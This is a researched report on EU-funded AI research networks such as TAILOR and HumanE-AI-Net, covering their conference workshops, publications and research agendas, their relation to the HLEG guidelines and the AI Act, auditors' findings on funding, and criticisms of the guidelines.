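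IJCAI-ECAI 2022's *Accepted Workshops* (2022) includes similar cases, such as meetings on AI safety, explainable AI and trustworthy federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay in separate places. The federated learning workshop's organisers included fairness, transparency, privacy and robustness in their definition of trustworthiness, and these are also among the HLEG's requirements. The full list of workshops names neither network.

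Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues, who organised the workshop, argued in *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)* (2022) that scores on AI benchmarks were rising much faster than the abilities the benchmarks were supposed to measure. A system can do well on one test and fail on another that supposedly needs the same ability. They wanted to borrow methods from psychology, where researchers define an ability before designing tests for it. The mismatch matters for the HLEG's robustness requirement, since nobody can certify a system as reliable with a test that measures the wrong thing. The workshop accepted 13 of 16 submissions and included a session by the OECD. Four of its reviewers worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the organisers credited no network in the acknowledgements.

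A workshop held the same day, on communication between people and AI, was closer to HumanE-AI-Net's subject. The call, Renoux (2022), *IJCAI-ECAI 22 Workshop on Communication in Human-AI Interaction (CHAI-22)*, defined communication as "the iterative process of establishing shared meaning" and invited psychologists and interface designers as well as AI researchers. The workshop had eight papers and two keynotes (Renoux, 2022, *CHAI@IJCAI-ECAI 2022*). Neither the call nor the report mentions HumanE-AI-Net. Two years later, the CHAI Workshop (2024) took place in Malmö at HHAI, a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence.

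People who took part in ECAI 2020 continued to appear at the conference after the networks had closed. ECAI 2025 (2025) listed 56 workshops for Bologna, including one on human-AI collaboration co-organised by Michela Milano and Alessandro Saffiotti. Another was the European Workshop on Trustworthy AI (TRUST-AI), and *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2025* (2025) explains its connection with the EU's AI Act. TRUST-AI (2025) reports 60 submissions and 37 short papers, making the workshop at least as large as TAILOR's in 2020. The second edition, in Bremen in August 2026, attracted 45 submissions (TRUST-AI, 2026). González-Castañé co-edited its proceedings, *Proceedings of the Second European Workshop on Trustworthy AI (TRUST-AI 2026)* (Følstad, Mentzas and colleagues, 2026).

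European research policy also returned to the main programme. AIhub's *What's on the programme at #ECAI2024?* (2024) lists a session on designing "ethical and trustworthy AI research policies" for Horizon Europe and a panel on AI regulation, but it does not connect either with a network. The 2025 workshop list names none of the EU's newer networks of excellence.

### Tutorials

No tutorial list from 2022, 2025 or 2026 names a network as presenter or funder. The IJCAI-ECAI 2022 brochure (2022) lists 27 tutorials, ECAI 2025 offered 22, and IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Tutorials* (2026) describes another 27. The newer networks are also missing from the 2025 and 2026 lists. These lists mainly give presenters and subjects, so they might not mention a grant.

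One tutorial from Vienna came close to TAILOR's central idea of combining learning with reasoning. KU Leuven's *Hybrid Probabilistic Inference with Algebraic and Logical Constraints* (2022) presented weighted model integration, a way to calculate probabilities when a problem mixes yes-or-no facts, continuous quantities and logical rules. Let $b$ stand for the yes-or-no facts, $x$ for the quantities, $\varphi$ for a rule and $w$ for a function that gives likelier situations more weight. The method adds up the weight of every situation that satisfies the rule:

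$$\mathrm{WMI}(\varphi,w)=\sum_{b}\int_{x:\,\varphi(x,b)}w(x,b)\,dx.$$

The probability of an outcome within a group is the weight of the situations in the group with that outcome, divided by the weight of the whole group. In an invented example, a bank approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 euros. Half of its applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Incomes are spread evenly between 20,000 and 60,000 euros in A, and between 10,000 and 50,000 in B. Approved applicants from A have a weight of 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375, and dividing by A's total weight of 0.5 gives an approval rate of 75 per cent. The same calculation for B gives 50 per cent. The bank can find this gap before it makes any decisions, but the accuracy of the result depends on its assumptions about incomes.

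The tutorial's page does not credit any network. Two of its presenters, Paolo Morettin and Andrea Passerini, returned in 2023 with a VeriLearn paper on the probabilistic verification of AI systems. The 2026 programme in Bremen, two years after TAILOR ended, included tutorials on automated machine learning and on combining logic with neural networks, both TAILOR themes.

### Where else the networks met

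The networks had their own meetings. The fourth workshop for the whole community of EU networks took place in Thessaloniki in June 2024. The platform had a half-hour session there, according to AI-on-Demand. The networks also ran summer schools with EurAI's advanced course and later with the European Summer School on AI. In 2022, TAILOR endorsed a workshop at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference.

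Researchers interested in HumanE-AI-Net's subject also had other venues. HHAI accepted eight workshops for its 2022 meeting, which began on 13 June, according to its call (HHAI, 2022). Two weeks later, 22 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to prepare a manifesto on human-centred AI. Dagstuhl's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022) names HumanE-AI-Net, along with Dutch and Danish research centres, among the initiatives that informed the discussion, but this mention, too, is not proof of funding.

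Even for the platform, ECAI 2024 was one of several events. Its staff had a booth at EGI2024, a scientific computing conference in Lecce less than three weeks earlier, as AI-on-Demand announced, and another at EBDVF, a European industry event on data and AI. For TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net, ECAI was probably a minor venue after 2020. This fits what the Commission had asked of them. A general conference is a good place to present results to outsiders, but the networks also had to agree on research agendas and train doctoral students, and their own workshops and summer schools suited that work better.

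## What came of the networks, and did they influence research or policy?

The ICT-48 networks produced thousands of papers, several research agendas and a doctoral academy, and gained some influence over how the EU spends its research money. Their influence on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is much harder to find. The Act repeats the HLEG's seven requirements but does not mention TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net or any event at ECAI.

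### Papers, joint projects and doctoral training

The first four networks produced close to 4,000 publications, according to the European Commission. The European Court of Auditors (2024) lists a grant of EUR 12 million for each. That comes to about EUR 12,000 per publication, enough to employ a researcher for a few months at most. The grants also had to cover exchanges, events and administration, so other funders probably paid for much of the work.

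A publication count cannot show what these researchers would have written without the networks. Most already had salaries, laboratories and colleagues, and a paper can count as a network's output even if its authors also thank three other funders. The Commission's figure comes without the comparison an evaluator would need to estimate what the money added, for instance with applicants who narrowly missed funding, or with the joint papers that the same laboratories wrote before 2020.

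Papers co-written by several partners are a better measure, since the Commission created the networks to connect scattered groups. CORDIS reports that TAILOR produced more than 100 scientific articles in its first 18 months, and that more than 14 of them involved two or more partners. If the true numbers were close to these minimums, about six articles in seven came from a single partner. The pandemic explains part of this, because the project held no physical meetings in that period, and joint work also takes time to publish.

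HumanE-AI-Net ran "microprojects", in which at least two partners worked together for one to four months on something they could share, such as a paper, a data set or a tutorial. After 18 months the network had started nearly 70 of them and had 82 publications, according to CORDIS. Projects this short let partners try out an idea without committing much time or money, though they suit small questions better than large ones. The network also encouraged partners to include work they were already doing elsewhere, so it is again unclear how much of the output depended on the grant.

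The four networks and VISION, the project that coordinated them, founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) to give doctoral students across Europe access to the networks' expertise. The Commission credits the networks with a standard doctoral curriculum, exchanges of researchers and summer schools. One summer school, which HumanE-AI-Net ran in 2021, had 60 students in Berlin and 50 online. VISION's reports include a "European AI PhD Curriculum Impact Assessment", but CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* describes it as the final report on a proposed curriculum. VISION had probably not yet had time to measure any effect on students.

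The Commission also lists results outside universities, including a service that detected deepfakes during the war in Ukraine, an algorithm that improves breast cancer prognosis and a chatbot for migrants. These could benefit the public more directly than papers do, but the Commission gives no figures on how well they work or how many people use them.

### The research agendas

TAILOR published a research roadmap for 2022 to 2030 and a *Handbook of Trustworthy AI*, an encyclopaedia for students and researchers. According to CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, one aim of the roadmap was to translate scientific work into technical requirements that industry would adopt. The handbook divides trustworthy AI into explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. It does not treat human agency and oversight, the first of the HLEG's requirements, as a separate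 dimension.

HumanE-AI-Net's updated agenda widened the idea of trustworthiness to include whether people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting" a system. This matters because a doctor may ignore a reliable system that she finds baffling. But a fluent system can also make people comfortable while giving them wrong answers, so a developer would need to measure reliability separately and check that people's trust rises and falls with it.

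In September 2023 six networks, the four from ICT-48 and two newer ones, published the first version of a joint research agenda, according to AI-on-Demand Platform's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). TAILOR and ELISE led the work. The 2024 edition identifies nine research challenges, which range from speeding up research with AI and robotics to building the technical foundations of trustworthy AI. It also adds safe, reliable and trustworthy foundation models as a priority. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, such as chatbots. The agenda covers their effect on AI research and their compliance with regulation. The grants for TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net ended in August 2024, so later projects did most of the work on the new priority.

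### The successor networks and the platform

The EU has since funded five more networks. The dates and grants below come from the auditors' overview, which leaves out euROBIN.

- ELSA (2022 to 2025, EUR 7.4 million) works on safe and secure AI.
- ELIAS (2023 to 2027, EUR 11 million) works on sustainability. ELIAS's *Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (2025) extends this from the environment to society and the individual.
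- ENFIELD (2023 to 2026, EUR 11.3 million) works on trustworthy and energy-saving AI for healthcare, energy, manufacturing and space, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.
- dAIEDGE (2023 to 2026, EUR 10.7 million) works on AI that runs efficiently across many devices.
- euROBIN works on robotics. It holds contests in which a team earns credit for its own performance and also when other teams reuse its software.

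On this schedule ELSA's grant has run out, ENFIELD and dAIEDGE are finishing in 2026, and ELIAS has another year. The EU is planning a larger structure called RAISE ("Resource for AI science in Europe"). Under CORDIS's *Apply AI*, a 2026 call for a pilot, leading institutes would form a distributed "European AI Institute" with a common research programme and jointly supervised doctoral students. Much of this repeats the ICT-48 call, which suggests that the Commission likes the model but doesn't think the earlier networks completed the work. The new call adds a requirement that every institute prove its excellence in AI research by objective criteria.

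The winners will have to work with the existing networks and share their results through the AI-on-Demand platform, so the platform is still part of EU plans five years after AI4EU closed. AI4EU reported 89 assets in the platform's catalogue at the end of 2021, and the European Commission (2024) reported more than 193,510. Neither figure measures how many people use the assets, and the two probably count different things. AI4EU had already made the platform interoperable with six others, and a platform can gain thousands of entries at once by connecting to an outside catalogue.

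Cortés and Scantamburlo, who ran AI4EU's ethics observatory, report that they published far less from early 2021 because the platform was moving to a new system, and that few people outside the technical team could access it for part of that summer. The next stage started late. According to the auditors, the Commission had to publish a call for it twice. They also found that the Commission had not assessed users' needs when it prepared the funding programme.

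### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The HLEG's influence on the AI Act is explicit in Recital 27, part of the Act's introduction, which cites the 2019 guidelines and lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles. The binding articles address most of the same topics for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan.

| HLEG requirement | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
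|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can supervise the system, override it and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of the data; the EU's data protection law still governs privacy |
| Transparency | Articles 13 and 50: instructions for operators, and notice to people who are talking to a machine |
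| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 10 and 16: checks for bias in the data, and accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Articles 12 and 17: automatic records, and named responsibilities for staff |

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rules in the table were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were late.

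The networks came too late to shape the original proposal for the AI Act much. Niklas and Dencik's *European Artificial Intelligence Policy* dates the Commission's White Paper on AI to 19 February 2020 and lists possible legislation, planned for early 2021, as its follow-up. The Commission selected the networks in March 2020, they started work that September, and the proposal appeared in April 2021.

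Individual researchers did influence the law, but through work done before TAILOR existed. Fredrik Heintz, later of TAILOR, and Barry O'Sullivan of EurAI both sat on the HLEG, whose guidelines the Act cites. Cortés and Scantamburlo write that the guidelines were inspired by the ethical framework of AI4People, a forum of politicians, companies and civil society groups.

Parliament and the member states negotiated over the Act until 2024, which gave the networks time to contribute. HumanE-AI-Net held a panel on AI regulation with Eva Kaili, a member of the European Parliament. *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (Törneholm, 2022) quotes Heintz as saying that legislation and standards "must be based on knowledge", which he said researchers could supply. The panel and Heintz's remarks show that the networks had contact with Parliament and hoped to inform legislation. A researcher may well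 have persuaded a legislator in private, but this evidence does not connect any clause of the Act to a network's research. The recitals do name the AI-on-Demand platform as a service that should support innovation and help companies comply.

Policy's influence on the networks is easy to document, because TAILOR and the organisers of the AI4EU and Humane-AI workshop at ECAI 2020 both started from the HLEG's guidelines.

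### A route into research funding

The networks could influence EU funding more directly through Adra, an association of companies and research bodies in AI, data and robotics. The Commission plans some of its research calls with Adra. Heintz, Belbachir and Curry wrote Adra's *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (2024) while Heintz was coordinating TAILOR. The Commission calls the networks' joint agenda a "significant contribution" to Adra's roadmap.

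Such agendas affect who gets funding. CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, the 2022 call for further networks, asked applicants to cover technologies that the latest Adra agenda prioritised. Researchers therefore help to set priorities for grants that they or their colleagues later apply for. They know the field better than most officials, but they also have an interest in the outcome. According to the auditors, grants planned with such partnerships made up only 15 per cent of AI grants in Horizon Europe by the end of 2022.

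### Were the guidelines too vague?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the HLEG, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He considered them deliberately vague and accused the group of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to delay binding rules. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final text dropped the term, and he blamed pressure from industry, which had far more seats in the group than ethicists did. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, criticised the group's later policy recommendations in 2020, mainly for paying too little attention to the power of companies that control data and computing infrastructure.

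Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere. The AI Act addresses part of his complaint by banning social scoring, but it does not cover military AI and so does not include his red line on autonomous weapons. The charge of industry influence fits the HLEG better than the networks, since the auditors found that the private sector had neither helped to plan the networks nor co-financed them.

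The vagueness caused trouble for researchers. At an AI4EU workshop in November 2020, Roberto Zicari, who had developed a procedure for assessing AI in healthcare, described how hard it was to match a philosophical idea such as fairness to machine-learning metrics. According to AI4EU's *Lessons learnt on Trustworthy AI made in Europe*, participants found no shortage of assessment tools but wanted the assessments themselves to be transparent and accountable. They seem right to want this, because a broad requirement lets researchers propose several measures, and a company can then pick the one on which its product does best unless it has to justify the choice.

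### Did the EU spend the money well?

The Court of Auditors examined EU support for AI research up to 2022 and found that many EU bodies managed the money without any committee to coordinate the projects. The EU had paid for three separate classifications of AI without coordinating them, including one from VISION, a coordination project. By August 2024 VISION had a first prototype of a map of European AI research, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*.

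The auditors also found that the Commission had no performance targets for its AI grants and did not collect data on results after Horizon 2020 projects ended. Completed AI projects produced fewer patent applications per euro than the programme as a whole, but this is weak evidence about TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net, which were still running and did mostly basic research. The lack of targets is a bigger obstacle to judging the two networks, because nobody had decided in advance what EUR 12 million should achieve.

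The Commission replied that it now labels AI projects in Horizon Europe and coordinates them with Adra's help. It agreed to follow up on results, partly through a questionnaire one to four years after a grant ends. But it refused to set targets specific to AI, arguing that the technology changes too fast and that more reporting would burden researchers. The first argument is weak, since targets for joint papers or the reuse of software would not go out of date with each new model. The second is stronger for small laboratories.

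The auditors counted EUR 1.4 billion of EU funding for AI in 2021 and 2022 by searching for AI terms in the titles of signed grants, while the Commission, which labelled the funding in its calls, reported more than EUR 3 billion. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), the member states agreed that measurable targets were necessary but preferred better use of results to more labelling. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) concludes that anyone who wants to scrutinise EU spending on AI still has to piece together fragmented data.

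### Severe risks from general-purpose models

Another criticism is that the networks' work on trustworthy AI rarely addressed the gravest risks from general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. The HLEG's requirements work best for a system with a known purpose. A bank, for example, can define fairness for its loan model and enforce a limit, as in the Moving Targets method presented at ECAI 2020. That kind of constraint is hard to apply to a chatbot, because millions of people use it for different things and nobody can list every permitted answer in advance.

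The main defence is that the networks wrote their proposals about three years before ChatGPT appeared. HumanE-AI-Net did invite people who worry about such risks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley spoke at one of its round tables, and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal gave a closing lecture at its 2021 course. Later, ELSA took up safety, and the 2024 agenda made foundation models a priority.

EU law addressed these risks separately. The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and under a July 2025 code of practice, developers of the most capable ones are expected to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.
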